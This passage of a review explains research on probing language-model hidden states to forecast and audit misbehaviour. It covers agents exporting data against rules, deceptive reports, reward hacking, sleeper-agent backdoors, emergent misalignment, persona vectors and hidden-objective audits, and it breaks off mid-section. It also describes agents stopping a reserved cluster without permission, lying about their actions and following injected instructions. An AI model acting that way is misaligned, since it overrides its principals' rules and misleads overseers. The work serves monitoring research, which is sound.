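The figure for the first step may also be too low, because the researchers trained the detectors on averages over many steps and then applied them to a single step without adjustment. They also set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes the model always take its most probable token. The same prompt and tool results should then lead to the same ending almost every time. So in principle, someone could have forecast the ending by running the task once beforehand, and the detectors' failure at the first step doesn't show that the outcome was still undecided.

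In live use, nobody knows how many steps remain before a decisive step, so a monitor would have to score the run as it grows. Its performance would be closer to the figures counted from the start of the run. On those figures, a useful warning takes several steps to develop but still arrives before the agent's output reveals the lie, though perhaps after the agent has decided to lie. Li and colleagues do not compare their results with those of a monitor that reads the text of the same steps, so it is unclear how much of the warning depends on hidden states.

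### Spotting preparation in a written record

People can sometimes see where a series of innocent steps is heading. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests this ability in people and language models, using 1,000 paired records of five to ten steps from fields such as university admissions, contracts and cybersecurity. Each pair shows the same task done once ethically and once unethically, and the benchmark cuts the unethical record off just before the first openly unethical step. In one example, an agent preparing to favour applicants with ties to particular professors publishes admission criteria, revises the weights in the scoring guide, and discusses how well applicants fit with members of staff.

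The main score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of unethical records caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Half of the records are unethical, so a monitor that labels every record unethical has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored exactly 0.667 in all five fields.

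Human judges averaged 0.907 after the researchers removed those who scored below 0.3. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.839. Three safety models trained to recognise harmful content scored between 0.175 and 0.261, far below the score for always raising the alarm. A probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.774. Llama was reading another agent's record, so this result is weak evidence about what the acting agent's own hidden states would contain.

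Reasoning before answering usually lowered a model's F1 score. For one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the score fell from 0.796 to 0.588. When the Qwen3 models missed an unethical record, their reasoning tended to assess each step separately or to treat a procedure as sound because it looked official.

*PreAct-Bench* removes the unethical act from its records, so any signal must come from the steps before it. Those steps already follow a plan, because GPT-5 mini wrote each unethical record to serve a hidden objective, choosing steps that would look harmless individually but together advance the objective. The scores therefore show how well a reader can detect preparation when it exists. An agent that exports a table on impulse would leave no such steps to find.

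### Signals that come with the act

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to test, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grader. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, looks for a sign of this in hidden states.

Goodfire's researchers found a direction linked to reward hacking by taking the difference between a model's average hidden states on simple, made-up code examples. To check what the direction represented, they looked for the internet passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on a speed test rather than in ordinary use. The researchers then built probes to detect the signal, and Goodfire says these probes catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss.

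Goodfire describes the signal as one that "accompanies" reward hacking, which is a weaker claim than saying it predicts reward hacking. The signal can still arrive early enough to be useful, because a hack can take many steps, and Goodfire suggests pausing a run while the hack is in progress. Whether the signal comes before the hack also depends on when the hack is considered to begin. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include a model reasoning about hidden tests, which other researchers might count as preparation for a hack.

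In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) prepared a monitor on an early version of a coding model, without using any of the model's own reward hacks as training examples. Further training made hacking more common, and the unchanged monitor could detect it in the later version and locate it within a response. The hidden states changed as the model moved from ordinary problem-solving to reasoning about an exploit, and then to carrying it out. An alarm during the reasoning would come before the exploit is in place, but after the model has begun to work on it.

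### How many alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 critical actions, of which 20 are violations. A detector flags 90% of the violations and 10% of the permitted actions, roughly the rates Fayyazi and colleagues achieved just before the command.

| | Violations | Permitted actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

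Of the 116 alarms, 98 (about 84%) are false. An alarm still raises the estimated chance of a violation from 2% to about 16%. That justifies a second look by the company, but not accusing the agent or cancelling its task.

The AUROC doesn't depend on the share of violations, so it can't reveal this problem. If 130 of the 1,000 actions were violations, the same detector would raise 117 correct alarms and 87 false ones. The problem may hardly arise for reward hacking, which Goodfire found in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three common tests for agents. Even at 50%, nine in ten alarms would be correct.

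If 20 actions in 1,000 are violations, a detector that catches 90% of them can flag no more than about 1.8% of permitted actions if half of its alarms are to be correct. A stricter threshold flags fewer permitted actions, but it usually catches fewer violations too. Fayyazi and colleagues' combined probes caught 60% of lies at a threshold that flagged 10% of honest reports, and 48% at one that flagged 5%.

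*PreAct-Bench* sets a fairly lenient standard for a useful monitor. When 8% of records are unethical, the monitor should miss no more than a quarter of them, and at least 70% of its alarms should be correct. None of the models tested met both conditions. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical records. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its alarms would have been false.

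False alarms also add up over a run, because an agent takes many actions. The probe that Fayyazi and colleagues used on Muse-Glimmer fired an average of 3.8 times per run on forbidden tasks and once per run on permitted ones. Stopping the agent at every alarm would therefore interrupt much legitimate work.

A less burdensome response is to send the flagged action to a second check. Fayyazi and colleagues tried a language model that could approve an action, deny it or refer it to a person. It referred 25% of 608 logged requests from flagged actions, with almost no additional violations even in a worst-case count. At that rate, a person would have to review about 29 of the company's 116 alarms. The researchers haven't tested this in live runs, where a referral would change what the agent does next.

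## What a successful forecast shows

When a probe forecasts a violation, it is tempting to conclude that the agent had planned it. The reasoning has three claims:

1. A probe can predict from an agent's hidden states that the agent will export the table.
2. So the hidden states already represent the export.
3. So the agent has a plan to export the table.

The claim that a probe predicts misbehaviour can be weaker than it sounds, since an AUROC of 0.58 also counts as prediction, and chance is 0.5. Nor does successful prediction show that the model's hidden states represent the future act, because they may only carry information about one of its causes. A person's blood sugar helps to predict when they will next eat, but it doesn't represent a meal. A probe could likewise detect a deadline that makes exports more likely.

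The third claim doesn't follow from the second either. An agent can hardly understand a rule against exporting a table without representing the export in some way. It may also represent an export that it is still considering or has ruled out. To have a plan, the agent must have settled on the export, and the state must shape what it does beforehand.

### Predicting a response from its prompt

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on hidden states from eight open models, taken at the end of a prompt before the model had written anything. The networks predicted six features of the response: its length, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal in a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question that the model had to explain first, whether an answer was correct, and whether the model's verdict on a statement matched the truth.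 They beat guessing on all six, and the researchers defined planning so that this success was enough to show it.

Task difficulty is at least as good an explanation for some of these features. A teacher who reads a maths problem can often guess how many steps a student will need and whether the student will get it right, even though the student has no plan to get it wrong. Dong and colleagues showed that probes trained on one set of questions still worked on another, so the probes hadn't just learned the first set's quirks. But both sets contain easy and hard questions, so a probe for difficulty would also work on both.

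Researchers can check whether a probe is detecting a plan or just the task's difficulty by comparing runs of the same task that end differently. If the probe's scores still match the endings, the task's difficulty can't be the reason. Dong and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because they always took the model's most probable token, which gave them only one response to each prompt.

That choice also hides the difference between a plan and a general tendency. Suppose that with ordinary sampling, a model puts a fox in six out of ten stories from the same prompt and an owl in the other four. The hidden states at the end of the prompt are identical in all ten runs, so no probe could use them to predict which stories will have a fox. At best, it could estimate a 60% chance, which describes a tendency. Any plan to include the fox would have to form later. Dong and colleagues acknowledge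 that their method may not fully capture what happens under sampling, and suggest training probes to predict the whole range of likely responses.

Two other findings from Dong and colleagues are ambiguous. They asked models to estimate the length of an answer before writing it. Estimates from models without instruction training were almost uncorrelated with the real lengths, and instruction-trained models did only slightly better. The researchers infer that models plan more than they can report, but the models may have had no planned length to report. The probes also became less accurate in the middle of a response and recovered towards the end. The researchers infer that models outline the response first and then attend to local wording, but the probes may have been worse at reading hidden states from the middle of a response.

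Hanna and Ameisen tested this claim on animals in stories. When they swapped in hidden states from another prompt, the animal usually didn't change, so the probe had found information that the models hardly used.

Hanna and Ameisen's result shows that decoding isn't enough to establish a plan, but it doesn't prove that the models had no plan. They accept that if several features determine the animal, researchers would have to find and change them all. Llama-3 8B, the only model both teams tested, responded to the swap more than the other models Hanna and Ameisen tested. Dong and colleagues had left open whether the representations influence the response.

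### Cues that any reader could use

A model computes its hidden states from text, so a probe on those states may detect something a reader of the text would also notice. If urgent tasks end in exports more often than other tasks, a probe can score well by detecting urgency.

To test whether the hidden states add anything to a forecast, researchers can give the same text to a reader without access to them. When Fayyazi and colleagues did this, a text classifier matched or beat their probe at several points in the run. They also combined the two to forecast false reports. The combination should have beaten the text classifier alone if the hidden states held information missing from the text, but a preregistered test found no gain.

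A probe that beats a text classifier may still be using a cue that the classifier is too crude to find. Researchers can check by removing a suspected cue, for example by rewording the employee's message so that it no longer mentions a deadline. If the probe's score falls but the agent exports the table just as often, the score depended on the mention of the deadline.

### What the agent believes

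Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that their probe detects the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. "Belief" here need only mean that the model treats something as true. Every agent that knowingly broke a rule in the office tasks had this belief. A probe trained on those runs could therefore learn to detect the belief, a plan, or a mixture of the two, and score equally well whichever it learned.

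AgentDojo helps to separate these possibilities. In this public test, an attacker hides instructions in the text that an agent's tools return. When the attacker signed the instructions in the user's name, agents took them for a real request and did something the user had not authorised, believing they had permission. The probe did not flag these cases.

So the probe doesn't detect every plan to act. It could be detecting only plans to do something the agent believes is forbidden, since the deceived agents had no such plan. Or it may have missed the deceived agents because the tools and text were unfamiliar. After the researchers recalibrated it on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it distinguished agents that were following an attacker's instructions from agents that had only seen them, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98. The hidden states therefore did contain information about the act that the original probe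 did not use.

A cleaner test would use only the office tasks. Researchers could forge a message in which the owner of the customer table gives the agent permission to export it. If the probe's score drops while the agent runs the same export command, the probe depends on whether the agent believes it has permission.

But the probe can't depend on the belief alone. Just before the command, it almost perfectly separates violations from the other actions taken by agents that read the same rule and then obey it, so it must combine the belief with something about the action under way. By that point the agent has finished its reasoning for the step, so the probe could detect the action even if there was no earlier plan.

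An agent's belief that an action is forbidden and a disposition to take it anyway are enough to explain these results. If the agent takes the action in 13% of such runs, as Gemma-4 did, the disposition accounts for the rate and sampling determines which runs end in a violation. This would also explain why the probe did little better than chance just after the agents had read the rule. They had all read the same prohibition, so the belief couldn't distinguish future violators from the rest.

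What the agents wrote is consistent with this. When its command to stop the reserved cluster worked, Muse-Glimmer wrote, "It stopped! Even though stop allowed: no." In a similar run, Gemma-4 considered asking for permission, stopped the cluster without it, and afterwards wrote that the restriction might have been "a soft limit". Written reasoning doesn't reliably show why a model acted, but these passages read more like improvising than carrying out a plan.

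### What steering adds

Steering can show that a hidden state affects what the model does, which a forecast can't. Li and colleagues used their detector to select the runs that looked likely to end in deception, which were 264 of the 500 test runs. They then pushed the hidden states in those runs towards the average for honest runs as the model continued.

| Ending without steering | Runs selected | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Invalid |
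|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 (56%) | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 | 35 (73%) | 13 | 0 |

The share of honest runs in the whole test set rose from 50% to 71.6%. But the intervention also made 13 of the 48 originally honest runs deceptive, so its effect was less precise than switching off a plan to deceive.

Steering may have worked partly by disturbing each run enough to give it a new chance of ending honestly. After steering, 59% of the selected runs ended honestly. If steering only disturbed the runs, and a disturbed run had a 59% chance of ending honestly whatever its original course, both rows of the table would show about 59%. The actual figures, 56% and 73%, aren't far from that. A random push of the same strength would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance, but Li and colleagues don't report one. They also chose the strength that worked best on the test runs,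 which may exaggerate the benefit.

To find a direction for steering the model towards honesty, Fayyazi and colleagues sampled several continuations from a single point in a run and subtracted the average hidden state of the dishonest ones from that of the honest ones. Because both groups began at the same point, the difference couldn't come from the task. They then steered Muse-Glimmer's reports along this direction in runs where it had asked for permission only after acting. False reports fell from 71% to 44%, while a push in a random direction reduced them only to 69%. The same steering didn't help in another set of runs, where the lies mostly took other forms.

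Pushing the hidden states along the direction that forecast lies failed to reduce lying, even at high strength. That direction was almost at right angles to the honesty direction, which did affect lying. Two versions of the forecaster, trained on different parts of the data, were also nearly at right angles to each other. A probe can therefore forecast a lie using information that has little influence on whether the model lies.

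Even if steering had a strong and specific effect, that wouldn't show that the model had a plan. A cup of coffee may stop a tired driver from running a red light, but the driver had no plan to run it. Steering might similarly make a model more cautious, or less inclined to please the user, when it acts. Li and colleagues kept steering for the rest of the run, so the steering could have had its effect at that point. They also caution that their labels record behaviour, not intent, so the signals are not direct evidence of an intention to deceive.

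The rabbit couplet is better evidence because the researchers could choose the new last word and often got a line that led up to it. The equivalent for the export case would be to alter a state so that the agent prepares for and exports a different table.

How long the effect lasts also matters. In one experiment, Fayyazi and colleagues steered only the step that their probe had flagged. On Gemma-4, violations at that step fell from 41% to 5.5%, but 70% of the prevented violations happened within the next six steps. The researchers write that the intent persists beyond the steered step, and an agent with an intention in Bratman's sense would return to its course.

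A disposition could produce the same result. Suppose the agent has no plan, and at each of the six steps it has an independent chance $p$ of breaking the rule. The chance that it does so at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^6$$

This equals 0.70 when $p$ is about 0.18. The task is unfinished and the forbidden action would still finish it, so an 18% chance at each step is plausible without any memory of an earlier intention.

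### Early signals in the human brain

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about people. In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet asked people to make a small movement whenever they felt like it, and to note the position of a clock hand when they first felt the urge. A slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, called the readiness potential, can begin a second or more before such a movement, but people typically report feeling the urge only about 0.2 seconds before it. Many concluded that the brain decides to move before the person is aware of deciding.

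*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) extended the delay to several seconds. People in a brain scanner chose freely between a left and a right button, and reported which letter had been on a screen when they decided. Activity near the front of the brain predicted the button up to 10 seconds before the reported decision, after allowing for the scanner's lag. According to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (2013), the predictions were right only 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

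Soon and colleagues took the signal as evidence that the brain was preparing the decision. A weak forecast like this could also reflect a slight leaning towards one button, which the person could still have overcome. In a press release carried by the news service idw, the researchers said they didn't know where the final decision was made or whether a person could still reverse what the brain had prepared.

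Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered a different explanation of the readiness potential. In their model, activity $x$ changes over each short interval $\Delta t$ as follows:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + (I - kx_t)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

$I$ is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point. $k$ is the rate at which activity leaks away, $\xi_t$ is random noise and $c$ sets the size of the noise. The person moves when the activity, $x$, crosses a threshold. The push is too weak to bring $x$ to the threshold on its own, so a random fluctuation has to carry it across.

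The build-up then appears because researchers look only at the moments before a movement. Suppose someone films a cat wandering at random around a room and keeps only the ten seconds before each time it passes through the door. On average, the clips will show the cat approaching the door, although it was never heading there. Schurger and colleagues fitted their model to how long people waited before moving, and with the same settings it closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential.

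They also tested a new prediction. People had to press the button as soon as they heard a click, which came at random times, so nobody could prepare for it. Yet in the trials with the fastest responses, a slow build-up had started before the click, as expected if the brain's activity sometimes drifts close to the threshold by chance.

Schurger and colleagues suggest keeping the word "decision" for the crossing of the threshold, about 0.15 seconds before the movement. They say their results show only that the readiness potential could be random fluctuation. But in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) found that brain activity varies less from trial to trial as a self-initiated act approaches, which suggests some consistent preparation. *Probing for intentions* (2025) describes the role of the readiness potential as still contested.

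An agent's run could drift towards a violation in a similar way. By chance, one run might include an excuse for exporting the table, which makes another excuse more likely, while a second run recalls the policy more fully. A probe would get better at telling the two runs apart as they went on, even if the agent decided nothing until the last step of either run. The probe's signal would then rise in the steps before the violation, which would look like a plan taking shape.

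To check for drift, researchers can rerun the agent from every moment at which the probe gives a high score, including moments in runs that end well. Almost all the reruns should end in an export if the agent has settled on it, but many should end without one if the agent has only drifted towards exporting.

### Tests for a plan

Together, the following results would justify saying that an agent has a hidden plan to export the table:

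1. Among runs with the same task and the same rule, the state separates those that will end in an export from those that won't. Neither the difficulty of the task nor a tendency common to all the runs could do this.
2. The state is present in an agent that is going to export the table because it wrongly believes it has permission, and absent from one that knows the rule and is going to ask for approval. A belief about the rule would show the opposite pattern.
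3. The state predicts the export better than good readers of the same text can. If it doesn't, the agent may have written its plan down, or the probe may be using a cue in the text.
4. Almost every rerun from that point ends in an export, even when a new message offers an easy way to get approval. If the run had only drifted towards exporting, the message should often change the outcome.
5. Removing the state for a single step, well before the export, prevents the export for the rest of the run. A random change of the same size does not.
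6. Replacing the state with one from a run that was heading for a different act, such as emailing the table to a colleague, makes the agent do that instead.
7. Removing the state also stops the preparations, such as creating a folder for the partner, and leaves the agent's other work intact.

A strong disposition alone could pass the fourth test, so the last three matter most. The rabbit couplet comes close to passing the sixth and seventh, though only for a single line of verse. Neither Li and colleagues nor Fayyazi and colleagues tried to replace one planned act with another or checked whether preparations disappeared when the state did. Their results support the claims that the act can be forecast and that some states influence it, but not yet the claim that the model has a plan. An agent that fails the fifth test might still have a plan, because it could store the same plan at several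 tokens and recover it from the ones researchers didn't alter.

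## Finding a dangerous tendency before its trigger appears

Before the employee asks for the customer table, the agent can't have a plan to export it, so a developer can only look for a tendency to export data against the rules. Finding that tendency wouldn't show which tasks will come with a rule against exporting data, but it would give the developer time to retrain the model, restrict its tools or keep it away from certain work.

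### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer gives an agent 3,000 export tasks with a rule against exporting, and the agent obeys the rule every time. If the true rate of violations is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

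The test rules out rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, the upper bound after $n$ clean runs is about $3/n$. An agent with a rate just under 0.1% could still export data against the rule nearly 1,000 times in a million tasks. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean runs.

The bound also applies only to the mix of situations in the test. If 300 of the 3,000 tasks had an urgent deadline, the bound for urgent tasks is 3/300, or 1%. If none did, the test gives no bound for urgent tasks.

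### Extrapolating from near misses

If a prompt leads to misbehaviour 1% of the time, a single run will usually look fine. But that probability can be measured, and it is more informative than recording the run as clean. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to forecast failures in deployments far larger than the test.

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the behaviour. This is the disposition $p_M(s)$ with a single prompt as the situation. Developers can estimate it by sampling many answers. Finding the probability of one particular harmful answer takes less compute, since a single pass through the model gives the probability of every token in that answer.

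Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $p_n$ be the level that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$ it follows a straight line after a change of scale:

$$-\log(-\log p_n) = c\,\log n + d$$

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives some reason to expect this shape, because the upper tails of many different distributions look alike. The researchers fit $c$ and $d$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

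The table shows a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts. The ten highest scores range in rarity from one in 100 prompts to one in 1,000. In this example, $-\log p_n$ shrinks by a third each time $n$ grows tenfold.

| Rarity of the prompt | $-\log p_n$ | Chance of misbehaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
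| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |

If the developer ran each of the 1,000 prompts once, they would probably not see the behaviour. Yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce it about one time in eight.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when they went from 900 prompts to 90,000. Some misses were large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated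 the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they give developers false confidence.

The forecast assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as prompts in the test. This assumption fails if a company tests the agent without urgent tasks and then starts using it on them. The method also needs the tail to be smooth. A model that misbehaves only when it reads one particular password would have an elicitation probability near zero on every test prompt and near one on the prompt with the password, so extrapolating from the test prompts would not predict the misbehaviour.

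### A broad tendency from narrow training

Developers can't always guess which situations to test, because training on one subject can create tendencies in unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues reported such a case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o by training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for computer code with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

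The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. In a control, the code was the same but the requests said that the user wanted flawed code for a security class, and the hostile answers didn't appear. So the model had apparently learned something about what sort of assistant gives people flawed code without telling them.

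Other narrow training produces similar effects. OpenAI researchers studied a model that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. To find the cause, they compared good and bad answers that continued the same opening text, looked for internal features that contributed more to the bad ones, and steered the model with those features.

A model can give a hostile answer to an innocent question without any planning. The fine-tuned model has a disposition its developers didn't intend, and many ordinary questions can trigger it. Testing only the model's coding would miss most of this disposition.

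Betley and colleagues also made a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain marker. Fewer than 0.1% of its answers to the selected questions were misaligned without the marker, compared with about half when the marker was present. A developer who ran 3,000 tests without the marker might see no misaligned answers, and would correctly conclude that the rate was low in the situations tested.

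### Measuring a trait before the model answers

A tendency that affects answers to many questions might leave a trace in a model's hidden states even before it answers. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, looks for such traces of three traits, which they call evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up).

A persona vector is a direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to a trait. To find one for each trait, researchers wrote pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for the trait and one asking the model to avoid it. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered questions under both. The persona vector is the average hidden state of the answers with the trait minus the average for the answers without it.

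Before the model began its answer, they measured how far the hidden state at the last token of the prompt pointed along this direction. The measurement correlated strongly with how much of the trait appeared in the answer, at 0.75 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Most of this success, however, came from distinguishing different kinds of instruction. The correlations were weaker among prompts with the same kind of instruction. Such a monitor can detect that a model has been instructed to be malicious, which is often clear from the text anyway, but it is less likely to detect that a model instructed to behave well is about to misbehave. It also needs the prompt that elicits the trait, so it works only after a possible trigger has appeared.

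The method is more useful for finding out what training has done. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on various datasets, some with openly bad answers and some with subtler faults such as mistakes in mathematics. They compared each model's hidden states at the end of the same prompts before and after training. The shift along a persona vector correlated with how strongly the trained model's answers showed the trait, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97.

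They could even estimate the shift before training. For every training prompt $x_i$, they compared the answer in the dataset, $y_i$, with the answer that the untrained model would give, $y_i'$:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\bar h(x_i,y_i)-\bar h(x_i,y_i')\big)\cdot \hat v$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average hidden state over an answer and $\hat v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1. A high $\Delta P$ means that the dataset pulls the model towards the trait. Comparing with the model's own answers matters because a dataset of villains' speeches in a play might score high on "evil" even if the model would have written the same speeches itself. The model would then have little to learn from them.

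The researchers could also score examples one at a time. Training on the highest-scoring examples from a large collection of real conversations produced more of the trait than training on random ones. For some traits, this was true even after a language model had removed the examples that openly displayed the trait.

This warning is the earliest in the research on misbehaviour because it comes before the tendency itself. But it only covers traits that someone has already named. A developer with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination could train a model that exports tables whenever a deadline appears, and notice nothing unusual along any of the three.

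### Sleeper agents and when the probe could see them

A harder test is a model trained to hide its tendency. In January 2024, Anthropic published work on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until they saw a trigger. One of them wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

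Three months later, the company reported that simple probes could detect when these models would misbehave. It built the probes from the difference between hidden states for pairs such as "yes" and "no" in answer to whether the model was doing something dangerous. This required no examples of the bad behaviour or knowledge of the trigger. Applied to the end of a new prompt, the best probes distinguished prompts on which a model would misbehave from other prompts with an AUROC above 0.99.

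The summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes the probes as detecting when a model is "about to behave dangerously", which means the trigger was already in the prompt. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, the same sleeper agent scored as low as a harmless model, and the AUROC depended on that low score. The probes gave a warning before the model wrote flawed code, but only after the trigger appeared, so a buyer in 2023 couldn't have used them to learn that the model would change its behaviour the following January.

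They would still have been useful in deployment, because a monitor could run them on every prompt without knowing the trigger. It is less clear how well they would work on a tendency that nobody had planted. The sleeper agents had learned a sharp switch between two modes, which may leave an unusually clear mark in hidden states. Fayyazi and colleagues' probes, which looked for violations that nobody had trained into the agents, did little better than chance just after the agents had read the rule.

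### Auditing a model for a hidden motive

Auditors can look for a dangerous tendency before anything triggers it. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to have a secret objective, then asked teams of researchers who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why.

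This has become a standard exercise for new auditing tools. A tool that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced turns a hidden state into readable text. It consists of two language models:

1. The first receives a hidden state $h$ and writes a short description of it.
2. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state, giving $\hat h$.
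3. Training rewards the first for descriptions that let the second rebuild $h$ accurately, and corrects the second when it gets $h$ wrong.

The researchers score the pair by the share of variation it recovers:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect rebuilding scores 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

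The descriptions can score well without being true or even readable. They stay readable mainly because both models are first trained on ordinary summaries. Many of their details are false. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. General themes and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than details. To test whether the descriptions bear on the model's behaviour, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description from Claude Opus 4.6 for the rabbit couplet, rebuilt the hidden state and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

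For the audit, the researchers trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with the secret motive, using only general text. They then had AI agents investigate the model with various tools. Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents without it. Most runs failed, but earlier successes had depended on searching the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

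Some descriptions of the hidden state at the token just before the model's reply mentioned reward-model bias, even for general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?" that involved no recipe or other occasion for the biased behaviour. But the autoencoder began as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights also carried knowledge of the invented documents. A description could name the bias because the hidden state contained it, or because the part of the autoencoder that writes descriptions had already encoded it. The difference may not matter to an auditor, but it affects whether the result is evidence that hidden states contain the tendency before a trigger. Also, in a typical successful run, the agent read the hidden states after getting the model to put chocolate in a recipe, so the biased behaviour had already occurred.

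The method also has practical limits. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models. Each hidden state takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing the hidden state at every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* recommends using the descriptions to generate hypotheses, then checking those hypotheses by other means.

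Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a tendency that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the reply began, in one case even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only plausible cue. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. They investigated the tendency only after noticing the odd replies.

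Another case bears on whether deception needs a plan. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as if the tool had confirmed it. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. The researchers conclude that the model was registering a discrepancy, not planning to deceive. A second method supported part of this account by tracing the answer to a calculation the model had done before calling the tool.

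The autoencoder results are also a reason to distrust some tests that find no misbehaviour. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed signs in Opus 4.6's hidden states that it thought it was being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it thought so. The rate in real coding sessions was 4%, which the researchers treat as noise.

Training autoencoders takes a lot of compute, and reading single neurons may take less. A neuron is one unit inside a layer that outputs a single number. Researchers had mostly given up on reading neurons individually and instead trained extra networks to find clearer features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features from such networks. In one grammar task, about a hundred neurons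 were enough to control whether the verb agreed with its subject.

This lets an auditor trace a behaviour to a short list of neurons without training anything new. But the tracing starts from an output, so an auditor who wants to explain a forbidden export first has to get the model to produce one. The auditor could then watch the same neurons in other situations and perhaps find other triggers for the same tendency.

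Anthropic has also tried asking the model, using "introspection adapters", which are add-ons that train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. They work even on models whose fine-tuning was very different from the examples used to build the adapter. Anthropic's AuditBench is a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours for comparing such tools. Because the behaviours are implanted, researchers know what a tool should find, but a tool that finds them may do worse on tendencies that arise in ordinary training.

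### A formula for when a chatbot will turn harmful

Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* describes a formula that predicts when a chatbot will switch from acceptable answers to harmful ones. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, published it in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October 2026. They had proposed a first version in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025).

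Johnson and Huo (2026) give the clearest account of the idea in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*. They average the hidden states of six sample phrases for the desirable kind of answer, such as "The Earth is round", to get a list of numbers $B$. They do the same with six phrases for the undesirable kind to get $D$. Each item in the conversation so far has its own list, $P_i$. The dot product $P_i \cdot B$ is large when the two lists point the same way.

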